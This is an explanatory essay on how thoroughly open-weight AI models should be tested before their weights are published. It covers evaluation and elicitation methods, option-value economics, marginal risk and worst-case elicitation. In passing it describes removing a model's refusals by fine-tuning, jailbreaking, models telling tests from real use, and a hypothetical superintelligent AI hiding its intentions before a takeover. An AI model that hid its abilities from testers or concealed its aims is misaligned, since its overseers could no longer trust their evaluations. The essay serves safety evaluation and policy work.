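# Irreversibility and marginal risk as standards for testing open-weight AI models before release

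## Open-weight models and the tests done before release

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, can be used only through a service its developer controls, like a chatbot website or a programming interface (API). Many leading developers test their models before release for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. These tests matter more for an open-weight model because a developer that has published the parameters has few ways left to limit what people do with them. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how demanding the tests should be and which results should count against a release.

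### Weights and what a downloader can do with them

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine what output it produces for a given input. During training, a program runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time, so the final values hold what the model has learned. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research written with guidance from over 100 experts, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Once training is finished, copying the weights costs almost nothing.

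People who download an open-weight model have the model itself, whereas users of a closed model send requests and get answers. A 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes what downloaders can do as a result. They can customise the model by fine-tuning it (continuing its training on data they choose), storing its weights at lower precision to shrink it, or merging it with other models. All of this takes far less money, skill and computing power than training from scratch. They can also run the model on their own machines without sending data to anyone, which matters to a hospital or a bank, and they can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

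Bengio and colleagues note that open weights let developers adapt models to minority languages with little training data, or to legal drafting and medical note-taking, and let outside researchers examine the complete model for flaws. The common label "open source" usually overstates how open these models are. Meta's licence for Llama, for example, restricts what users may do, and the company does not publish its training code. Some developers of closed models offer partial access by letting customers fine-tune a model through an API without releasing its weights.

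### What a developer can still do after release

Safeguards are measures against misuse, either built into the model or placed around it. A developer builds them in by training the model to refuse requests such as those for help with a nerve agent. Safeguards around the model include filters on its inputs and outputs, monitoring of how people use the service, and bans on accounts that abuse it.

The developer of a closed model can change both the model and the safeguards around it after release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists updating the filters, watching for suspicious patterns of use, revoking a customer's access, and shutting the system down. If the developer corrects the model itself, everyone gets the correction at once because they all use the developer's copy. The developer can also restrict access from the start. In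 2026, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company limited it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. An open-weight model of comparable ability becomes available to attackers and defenders at the same time.

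Publishing the weights removes most of these options:

- **Monitoring and bans.** The model runs on other people's computers, so the developer sees no requests and has no accounts to close.
- **Filters.** These are separate programs. A downloader who does not want them does not run them.
- **Refusals.** They stay in the weights at first, but a downloader can fine-tune them away.
- **Patches.** The developer can publish a corrected version. Nobody has to install it, and the old copies still work.
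- **Withdrawal.** Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can delete their copy. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a real obstacle to casual misusers, but anyone determined can find the model elsewhere if someone has saved or re-posted it.

NTIA noted that people who run very large models tend to rent space in commercial data centres, where a legal demand to take a model down has more effect than it would on a file on somebody's laptop. The takedown still depends on other companies' cooperation.

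People can also bypass the safeguards on closed models. Users get around refusals with carefully worded prompts, which is known as jailbreaking, and researchers have removed a closed model's safety training by fine-tuning it through its API. The difference is that a closed model's developer can respond after learning of such a method.

### How developers test for misuse

Tests for misuse concentrate on offensive hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang sorts the tests into automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. Many companies have published policies promising to add safeguards or hold a model back if tests show that it crosses a stated capability threshold.

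In an automated assessment, a program gives the model questions or tasks and marks the results. LAB-Bench, for example, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biology research tasks such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. A virology test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio has 322 questions, written by virologists with doctorates, about the practical knowledge needed to run laboratory experiments. Other assessments have the model carry out a multi-step task, such as breaking into a practice computer system. These tests are easy to repeat and cover many topics, so they are good for comparing models. They are poor at capturing real misuse, in which a person tries something, fails, and comes back with a new question.

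In red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help out of the model. They can judge things that a multiple-choice score misses, such as whether the model can plan a new experiment or tell a promising idea from a poor one. Anthropic's red-teaming of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, for example, led to the judgement that the model multiplied what a researcher could get done but did not come up with truly novel insights. The results depend heavily on who the specialists are and what resources they have, so a different team might have got more out of the same model.

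A human uplift trial measures how much a model changes what an ordinary person can do, which neither of the previous methods does. The design comes from medicine. One group works on a task with the model, a control group works without it, and the difference in their performance is the uplift. In a trial from March 2026, researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley gave novices a set of biosecurity knowledge tasks. Those with access to several leading language models were roughly four times as accurate as those who had only an internet search. The effect is large, but the tasks measured knowledge, and producing a pathogen takes much more than answering questions about one. Zhang also points out that the results of such trials depend on the participants, the tasks and the time allowed, and that people who rely on them often don't know how far a given study generalises.

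All of these methods are better at detecting danger than at establishing safety. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Montreal institute Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If a model does the dangerous thing, the testers know that it can, but if it doesn't, it may be incapable or they may have tested it the wrong way.

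### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, a review of company safety policies, quotes a definition that Zhang traces to Microsoft. The definition covers fine-tuning the model on the skill being tested, improving the prompts, connecting the model to tools, and having several copies work together. It also calls for testers to match their effort to the resources of the attackers they have in mind. The reviewers thought this was sound but wanted more detail about those resources.

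The elicitation gap is the difference between the abilities a test brought out in a model and those someone could bring out later. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 gives a harmless example. It puts a model into simple puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. At each step the model receives a grid of coloured squares and a list of legal moves, and it has to work out the rest by trying things. The score compares the number of moves the model needs with the number a person needs on first seeing the game. A model scores 100% if it finishes every level in no more moves than the person.

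In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the test setup. OpenAI turned on one setting that let the model keep its reasoning between moves and another that condensed the record of a long game. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

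In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, outside researchers Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote software that had the model express the rules of each game as a small computer program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan ahead. When the model did badly on a game, the researchers gave it a second run with more time to reason and kept the better score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with no change to its weights.

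Even a more capable model's score can depend heavily on the test setup. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's next flagship model at its highest reasoning setting. The model scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only notes it had chosen to keep, and 98.6% in a setup that preserved its reasoning.

A result such as "the model scored 13%" is incomplete without an account of the elicitation, meaning how testers drew out the model's abilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test configuration unless it describes the elicitation. It cites work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation affected results on some tasks much more than changing the model version.

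### When the gap comes to light after release

If the task had been harmful, OpenAI might have judged GPT-5.6 Sol safe to release because of the low first score. Because the model is closed, the company could still have stopped further exposure once it learned what the model could do with better software around it. It could have blocked such requests, closed the accounts making them, retrained the model or restricted it to vetted customers. These measures would not have undone harm already done, and they would have depended on OpenAI noticing the problem.

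If the weights had been public, the developer could have done little after the same discovery except warn people and test the next model better. Anyone who had downloaded the model would still have it, along with the method for getting more capability out of it.

The gap is also likely to be wider for an open-weight model. Users of a closed model are limited to the prompts, tools and fine-tuning options that the service allows, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it however they like, even years later with techniques invented after the test. A developer that tests a model before publishing its weights is therefore forecasting what other people will manage to do with it for as long as copies exist.

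### Two standards

Bengio and colleagues observe that some people want special requirements for open-weight models, such as more rigorous testing, while others want special exemptions for them. This debate involves two standards for testing and release, irreversibility and marginal risk.

Because nobody can recall published weights, the irreversibility standard calls for a developer to test a model more rigorously before publishing its weights than before offering it as a closed service. It also calls for tests of the model as an attacker could modify and equip it.

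Under the marginal-risk standard, whether a release is acceptable should depend on its marginal risk, which is the risk with the release minus the risk without it. NTIA used the approach in 2024, comparing open-weight models with closed models, with other technologies such as search engines, and with models whose weights were already public.

How thoroughly must a developer test a model before publishing its weights, and what should it compare the results with? Suppose testers find that a new model gives a novice more help with a dangerous task than a search engine does, but about as much as an open-weight model released a few months earlier. The testers may have missed something that a more determined effort would have revealed, and the danger they measured may already exist in the world.

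## Why irreversible decisions call for more evidence

OpenAI made an early version of the irreversibility argument in 2020, when it offered its language model GPT-3 only through an API, having published the full weights of the previous model, GPT-2. In a comment to NTIA on open-weight models, OpenAI (2024) quoted its reasons from that time. Selling access would help pay for its research. The company also found it hard to predict how people would use the model, so it thought it safer to start with an API and widen access gradually than to publish a model "where access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

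The comment describes how OpenAI and Microsoft used this control to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. OpenAI pointed out that it could not have done this if the weights had been public. The company has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to its models, but the argument's validity doesn't depend on who makes it. Economists worked out a general version in the 1970s, for decisions about forests and roads.

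### What a developer cannot undo

The spread of copies after a release is irreversible, but the harm people do with those copies may or may not be permanent. If criminals encrypt a company's files, the company can restore them from a backup, whereas a death is permanent. Someone might also use a closed model to cause a death, but the developer could then shut the model down. Irreversibility here is a property of the decision to publish, which no later decision can undo without unacceptable sacrifices.

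In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) warns that "irreversible" is an ambiguous word. Every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Sunstein thinks environmentalists who use the word usually mean either that a loss differs in kind from other losses, as the extinction of a species does, or that it is worth paying to keep a choice open while information is missing. The case for testing open-weight models more rigorously rests on the second meaning.

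Irreversibility alone is not a reason for caution, because an irreversible release can be close to harmless, as GPT-2's was. In 2019 OpenAI was unsure whether people would use the model for things like phishing emails, so it released versions of it in stages and looked for misuse after each one. It saw no significant misuse and published the full weights. Nobody can recall those weights now, but there is little reason to do so, since any free chatbot writes a better phishing email.

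Irreversibility is distinct from severity, which is how bad the outcome would be, and from uncertainty, which is how little the developer knows about it. A developer that knew its model was harmless could publish it without further tests, and one that knew its model would let any novice make a pathogen wouldn't need further tests to decide that it should not publish. Evidence is most useful to a developer that does not know which kind of model it has and cannot correct a mistake after publishing.

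A developer that keeps a model closed can publish the weights later, but it cannot recall them once they are published. Keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee control, because thieves could copy the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Withdrawing a closed model also hurts the people who have come to depend on it. Even so, the developer of a closed model can usually still choose whether to publish or withdraw it.

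### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until information that could change it arrives. The idea comes from two papers on environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. They began by objecting that studies of pollution damage had treated an uncertain quantity as if it were certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

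Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version of the model. There are two periods. In the first, someone decides whether to develop a piece of land, and development is permanent. At the start of the second period the uncertainty disappears, and if the land is still intact they can decide again. Applied to a model's weights, with R for the second-period value of releasing them and W for the second-period value of withholding them, the formula is:

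option value = E[max(R, W)] − max(E[R], E[W])

E[ ] means the average over the possible cases, weighted by their probabilities. The first term is the average result when the developer can pick the better action in each case. The second is the best average result it can get by picking one action for all cases. The difference can never be negative, because a developer that knows the facts can always do at least as well as one that doesn't.

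Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a model whose public weights would bring benefits to everyone of 10 in the first period and 90 in the second, in any unit. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case there is also a loss of 500 whenever the developer publishes the weights. If the developer never publishes them, the model is worth 0.

If the developer publishes now, the expected value is 10 + 90 − 0.1 × 500 = 50. This passes a simple cost-benefit test because it is positive. If the developer instead waits one period, learns whether the model is dangerous, and publishes only if it is safe, the developer gives up the first 10 but has a 90% chance of earning 90. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.9 × 90 = 81, which is 31 more than publishing now.

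The improvement comes entirely from the information. A developer that waited and learned nothing would publish in the second period for an expected 90 − 50 = 40, which is worse than publishing at once. The option value is the difference between waiting with and without learning, 81 − 40 = 41. It can also be calculated from the 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case the developer avoids a loss of 500 but gives up a benefit of 90, so the expected gain is 0.1 × (500 − 90) = 41. Delay loses 10, which is less than the 41 gained from learning, so waiting is better. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), an early paper on business investment, states the general rule that one should commit only when the loss from deferring exceeds the expected value of the information that waiting would bring.

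The answer changes with the probability of danger:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Publish now | Wait and learn | Wait without learning | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 1% | 95 | 89.1 | 85 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 50 | 81 | 40 | 41 |
| 30% | −50 | 63 | 0 | 63 |
| 100% | −400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the chance of danger is 1%, the developer should publish immediately, although the decision is just as irreversible as at 10%. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defend Arrow and Fisher against the misreading that an irreversible action is always wrong. Irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting, and one then weighs them against the costs as usual. With these figures, waiting becomes the better choice once the chance of danger passes about 2.4%, but immediate release would pass the simple cost-benefit test up to 20%. Between 2.4% and 20%, a developer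 that ignores what it could learn by waiting publishes too early.

The table also shows that irreversibility creates no option value without uncertainty. The option value is zero in the top and bottom rows, where the developer already knows the truth. The loss of 500 represents severity. If it were 5,000, waiting would be the better choice at any chance of danger above about 0.2%. If it were only 80, a dangerous model would still be worth publishing in the second period, because the benefit of 90 would exceed the loss. Learning the truth would then not change the decision, so the option value would be zero at every probability.

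### When the result fails

The prospect of information favours the choice one can take back in some kinds of decision, but not all. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that it does so for all-or-nothing choices. Later information is useless to someone who has already committed, so better information can only make holding back more attractive. The same is true in Epstein's model of a planner who can pave over farmland bit by bit. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land they pave in the first period.

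For other choices about how much to do, the prospect of better information does not always favor holding back. Take a saver who doesn't know what return next year's investments will bring. Money spent today is gone, so expecting better information next year is a reason to spend less now. But the saver also expects to invest more wisely and so be better off next year, which is a reason to spend more now. In Epstein's model, which effect is stronger depends on how strongly the saver dislikes risk. Expecting better information leads the saver to save more if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1 and less if it is above 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly 1. Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a firm that has to order machines before it knows the price of its product.

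Economists disagree about how much these exceptions matter. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that later writers mistook sufficient conditions for necessary ones, and that the real exceptions are somewhat special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* likewise finds that the effect holds more widely than generally recognised, but confirms that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

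Publishing the weights of a particular model is an all-or-nothing choice, so the exceptions don't apply to it. They could matter to a developer deciding how capable a model to publish from a family of several sizes.

### What a better test is worth

Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied when to act. The claim that developers should test open-weight models more rigorously needs a further step, because testing lets developers get information without waiting for it.

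With the same figures, the developer can now run a test before the first period begins. If the test finds the danger, the developer withholds the model and gets 0. If the test misses it, the developer releases the model. For simplicity, we assume the test takes no time and never raises a false alarm.

With open weights, missing a danger has a net value of 100 − 500 = −400. A test that catches the danger half the time gives an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 400 = 70. A test that catches it 90% of the time raises the expected value to 86, a gain of 16.

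Now suppose the developer offers the same model as a closed service, notices the harm after the first period and withdraws the model. By then the model has done 100 in harm and earned 10, so missing the danger means a net loss of 90. The same two tests are now worth 85.5 and 89.1, so the better one is worth only 3.6 more.

| | Test catches danger 50% of the time | Test catches danger 90% of the time | Value of the better test |
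|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 70 | 86 | 16 |
| Closed, withdrawn after harm | 85.5 | 89.1 | 3.6 |

If the better test costs 10, the developer should run it before publishing weights but skip it before launching a closed service. This is the main argument for testing open-weight models more thoroughly, and it holds even if the open-weight model is no more capable or likely to be dangerous than the closed one. The two releases differ only in what happens after a mistake. In practice the tests would differ too, since a test for open weights has to cover the ways an attacker could modify the model.

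In both rows the better test is worth 4% of the loss from a missed danger, so the gap comes from the difference between a loss of 400 and one of 90. That difference depends on how much harm the closed developer prevents. It is plausible for misuse that goes on for months, such as fraud or hacking, where closing accounts early prevents most of the damage. It is much less plausible for a biological attack, because closing an account won't stop someone who needed the model's help only once and already has it. For that kind of misuse, a closed model's developer may lose almost as much from a missed danger as an open model's, and should test almost as hard. OpenAI said in its comment that developers of very expensive models should assess them for catastrophic risks however they plan to release them.

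Real tests also produce false alarms. In this example, withholding a safe model counts as a loss of 100, and nine models in ten are safe. If the more demanding test also wrongly failed an extra 18% of safe models, the gain of 16 would be gone. A developer arguing for more demanding tests therefore has to show that they are more accurate, because a test that only fails more models could make matters worse.

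### Whether the premises hold

Both examples assume that nobody can undo a release, that more information will come, that this information could change the decision, and that it is worth getting.

Nobody can undo the spread of copies, but the danger they pose can shrink. Software companies patch the flaws that a published model can find, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders better. OpenAI expected capabilities that only a few companies had in 2024 to spread widely eventually, and it recommended using the time before then to prepare. For example, the operators of power grids and other critical systems could get early access to a model. OpenAI compared this to how security researchers keep a vulnerability quiet until the people responsible have had time to fix it. Delay can therefore be worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing. If a period of preparation halved the loss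 from 500 to 250, waiting without learning would be worth 90 − 25 = 65 in the example, against 50 for publishing now.

The weakest premise is that waiting will bring information. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn as conditions for option value, and the examples assumed that the developer was certain to learn the truth. Suppose instead that the truth might not come out during the waiting period, in which case the developer publishes without having learned anything. Waiting then beats immediate release only if the probability of learning the truth is above about 24%.

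The source of the information matters. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, which doesn't require taking the irreversible step, from dependent learning, which does. Biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants while the forest stands, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. The case for at least some development is stronger if only development produces the information, although how much depends on how quickly the returns to learning diminish.

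Both kinds of learning apply to AI models. Developers can run laboratory tests, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials without publishing anything. But OpenAI also wrote in 2023, and repeats in its comment, that a company can learn only so much in a lab because it cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* raises the possibility that the dangers of open-weight models will become clear only after a major misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes it easier for laboratory tests to miss a dangerous capability.

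A developer can gather some of the evidence by running the model as a closed service first. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), which models how companies adopt AI tools, treats a limited pilot as an alternative to both committing and waiting. The pilot is better than waiting when what the company learns from it is worth more than it costs. Suppose that in the release example only real use reveals the danger. The developer opens a closed service in the first period. If the model is dangerous, the developer withdraws the service after a harm of 100. If the model is safe, the developer publishes the weights in the second period. This plan is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 90 = 81, compared with 50 for publishing at once and 40 for waiting and learning nothing.

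That calculation overstates the case for the closed service in two ways. Some benefits, such as running the model on a hospital's own machines, require open weights, so the first period might yield less than 10. A closed service also shows only what people do with the model while its safeguards are in place, not what they would do after removing the refusals and retraining the model for months. A year without incidents behind an API is therefore weaker evidence about the safety of an open release than about the safety of the API itself.

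The information can change the decision only if the developer is willing to act on it. Tewari notes, drawing on earlier work in management, that waiting counts as an option only if there is a real choice to make later. If a company has promised its investors an open model by the autumn and will release it whatever the tests find, more thorough testing does not benefit the public. OpenAI lists brand, recruitment and attracting outside developers among the reasons companies invest in open releases, and all of these reasons remain after a bad test result. The result may also make no difference to the decision because a similar model is already public, which is the concern of the marginal-risk standard.

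The last premise concerns the value lost through delay and the expense of testing. In the waiting example, the first period brings in only 10 of the 100, so delay loses little. If the first period were worth more than 41, publishing at once would be right. AI models lose value quickly as better ones appear, and an open-weight model that spends six months in testing may arrive when few people still want it. This supports faster tests as much as weaker ones. OpenAI estimated that testing the largest models would cost no more than a small fraction of what it costs to develop them. For small models, it thought such tests could use a substantial part of the training budget for little gain in safety, and it recommended against expecting them.

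### What withholding costs

Delay also causes irreversible losses. Sunstein gives the example of an oil project in Alaska. If it starts five years late, people can never get back the use of the oil they would have had in those years. Similarly, releasing an open-weight model a year late does nothing for people who needed it during that year to translate medical advice into a language that no commercial service supports.

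In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires regulation of anything that might do serious harm, even without proof that it will. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that this is paralysing, because regulating and doing nothing both carry risks and the principle therefore forbids both. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, accepts a narrower principle for irreversible harms, under which regulators give something up to keep an option open. He warns, however, that such harms can lie on all sides of a question and that regulation can itself cause them.

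This criticism applies less to option value than to the strong principle, because the option-value calculation includes both sides of the decision. It can also favour action. In climate policy, Sunstein observes, worry about irreversibility leads to "act, then learn", because greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries and cutting emissions now keeps more choices open. For model weights, the same reasoning favours holding back, because publishing is the irreversible step.

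Supporters of open weights think that withholding them may also close off choices permanently. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, summarises a letter of 24 July 2026 that Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed. The signatories argue that relying solely on closed models isn't inherently safe, because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander raises a political concern. He thinks that open weights are the only way for an AI to be truly its user's property, and that if AI becomes central to the economy, this could decide whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

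A society that had organised itself around a few closed providers might find that very hard to reverse. But this harm would come much more from keeping weights closed permanently than from testing one model for two more months. In the waiting example, waiting is ahead by 31, so publishing at once would be better only if the delay caused lasting damage of more than 31, on top of the 10 already counted. One delayed release is unlikely to cause that much damage, but a testing regime so expensive that only the richest companies could ever publish weights might do so.

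### Waiting for the first harms

Alexander also argues that people who worry about AI should not use their political influence to seek a ban on open weights until something goes wrong. He is neutral about open weights and doubts that they can last. In his view, the public hates to pay for preparation but reacts, or overreacts, once a disaster has begun. Pressing for early action is therefore worth the effort only when the first sign of harm, which he calls the "first foreshock", would come too late. He thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI is such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike.

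Alexander argues that misuse of open weights mostly doesn't meet this standard. He expects criminals who use open models for hacking to do some billions of dollars of damage, and governments to step in long before the internet collapses. Biological attacks are scarier, but the people who attempt them are usually bad at it. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so the first effect would be something like an anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one. Alexander expects that to be enough for a government to ban everything.

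He acknowledges the strongest counterargument, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one in the short time between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He answers that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that the hacking alone should get people's attention.

A later ban can stop new releases but does not recall published weights. Alexander's gradual sequence therefore protects the public only if the models already in circulation when a harm causes alarm can't do much more damage than that harm did. There are reasons to doubt this. The first person to do serious damage with a model may not be the one who gets the most out of it. Alexander is somewhat reassured that people who download a model can't improve on it as a leading laboratory could, but they can still retrain it or build better software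 around it, like the software that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

His own figures suggest an easier way to get the same warning. He puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones and expects that gap to continue. If it does, people will usually have used a closed model of similar ability for half a year before an open-weight developer has to decide whether to release. Signs of trouble could appear in the closed model first, while its developer can still switch it off. An open-weight developer could delay release by a few months to wait for that evidence, provided that the closed developers report what they see.

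One can agree with Alexander about a ban and still want more thorough testing before release, because these are separate decisions made by different people. Alexander is asking whether campaigners should push for a ban. Delaying a ban also has option value, since a government that doesn't pass one today can still do so next year, and Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. But a developer that publishes weights in the meantime cannot take them back, and testing the model more thoroughly beforehand doesn't use up any of the campaigners' influence.

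## Worst-case elicitation before weights are published

The irreversibility standard calls for worst-case elicitation, which means testing a model after modifying and equipping it as a capable attacker could. Running the usual tests for longer would not achieve this, because they use the model as the developer ships it, with its refusals intact.

Few developers report doing worst-case elicitation before they publish a model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews the technical reports for the most-downloaded 2025 language model from each of ten organisations. Six of the reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, some in only a sentence or two. Only the report for OpenAI's gpt-oss covered tests on a deliberately modified model, though the other nine developers may have run such tests without publishing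 them.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

An ordinary test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. If testers get a model to solve 40% of a set of tasks, anyone who repeats their procedure can expect about 40%, and someone with a better procedure may get more.

Let T be the set of procedures the testers tried, where a procedure includes any retraining, tools and software. Let A be the set of procedures attackers will be able to use for as long as copies of the model exist. If C(p) is what the model achieves under procedure p, then:

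measured capability = the largest C(p) for p in T

capability that matters = the largest C(p) for p in A

Ordinary testing covers only a small part of what attackers can do with an open-weight model, because it leaves out every method that changes the weights. Worst-case elicitation covers more methods. If the testers have more skill and money than the attackers, they will also try methods that no attacker can carry out yet, and the measured figure may exceed what attackers can achieve today. This brings the result closer to an upper bound, but it still falls short of one because people keep inventing techniques after release that the tests did not cover.

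### Safeguards, training and tools

Testers start by assuming that the safeguards are gone, so they work with a version of the model that does not refuse. Otherwise they could mistake a refusal for an inability. This assumption is reasonable even for attackers with no technical skill, because other people have already removed the safeguards from many models. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted some 7,000 models on Hugging Face that users had fine-tuned to have no safeguards.

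The testers then train the model further. Training it only to stop refusing requests shows what it can already do. To find out what abilities an attacker could add, testers also have to train it on the dangerous subject or something close to it. The attacker's training does not have to look malicious, since much of what makes a model better at laboratory biology or computer security also makes it more useful for misuse.

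Casper and colleagues note that compressing a model or merging it with another can weaken its safeguards, as fine-tuning can, but that researchers have mostly tested defences against fine-tuning alone. No developer can test every combination of changes, and nobody yet knows which ones are safe to skip.

Testers also need to give the model the tools an attacker would have, such as web search, a computer for running code, and software that splits a long job into steps and checks each one. Search is especially important in biology because it lets a model look up facts it never learned.

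### How much people have added to fixed weights

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure these gains. It expresses each gain as how many times as much computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If a model with a web browser scores as well as a model without one that was trained with five times as much computing power, the browser's "compute-equivalent gain" is 5.

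Most of the surveyed techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a 20-fold increase would have. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much computing power as its original training, and for most techniques the figure was below 1%.

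These estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and, as they warn, the inventors of a technique tend to report the tests on which it does best. The gains were also often narrow. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. Developers now build several of these techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, into their models before release, so the 2023 figures don't apply directly to current models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, expected further training to bring gpt-oss targeted improvements rather than dramatic general ones, because OpenAI had already trained it heavily.

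Later experiments measured the gains directly. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, took an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and asked how much better at hacking it could get without help from a human expert or a stronger model. Their main test used exercises from a competition for high school students, in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking a program or a code. They tried five kinds of improvement:

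- giving the model more attempts at each exercise
- allowing it more steps in each attempt
- having it rewrite its own instructions after a failure
- fine-tuning it on its own successful attempts
- having it redesign the software that organised its work

At the start, the model solved 58% of the exercises in a single attempt. Using eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36, the researchers raised this rate by more than 40%, to above 80%. Rewriting the instructions gave the most improvement for the money. Fine-tuning on only 33 successful attempts also helped on exercises the model had not seen.

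Part of that gain comes from allowing more attempts, which attackers don't always get. Someone trying to crack a file on their own computer can try as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the two situations separately. They also used school-level exercises, so their result does not show that $36 would buy the same improvement against a well-defended company.

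*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular, reports that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in hacking tasks. The budget limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model can process before it has to stop. AISI later ran leading models with large budgets on tests in areas including software engineering, mathematics and healthcare, and found that tests with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate what models can do, especially newer ones. According to the news site The Decoder, success rates rose by up to 25%.

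GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose much more, from 13% to 95%, after outside researchers wrote better software for it. The gain seems to depend heavily on how poor the first setup was, so developers can't add a standard percentage from these studies to their own results. The AISI finding on newer models also suggests that an allowance based on older models could be too small.

### The assumed attacker

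How far testers should push a model depends on who they think might misuse it. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve companies and found that many describe attackers only as "low skilled" or "well-resourced", or not at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such descriptions. Zhang proposes describing every assumed attacker by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers:

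| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Writes prompts in existing apps | Invents new techniques |
| Prior knowledge of the field | None | Mastery and original work |
| Organisation | One person or a few people doing everything | Institution of 100 or more |
| Equipment and facilities | What anyone can buy or download | Large permanent facilities |
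| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months |

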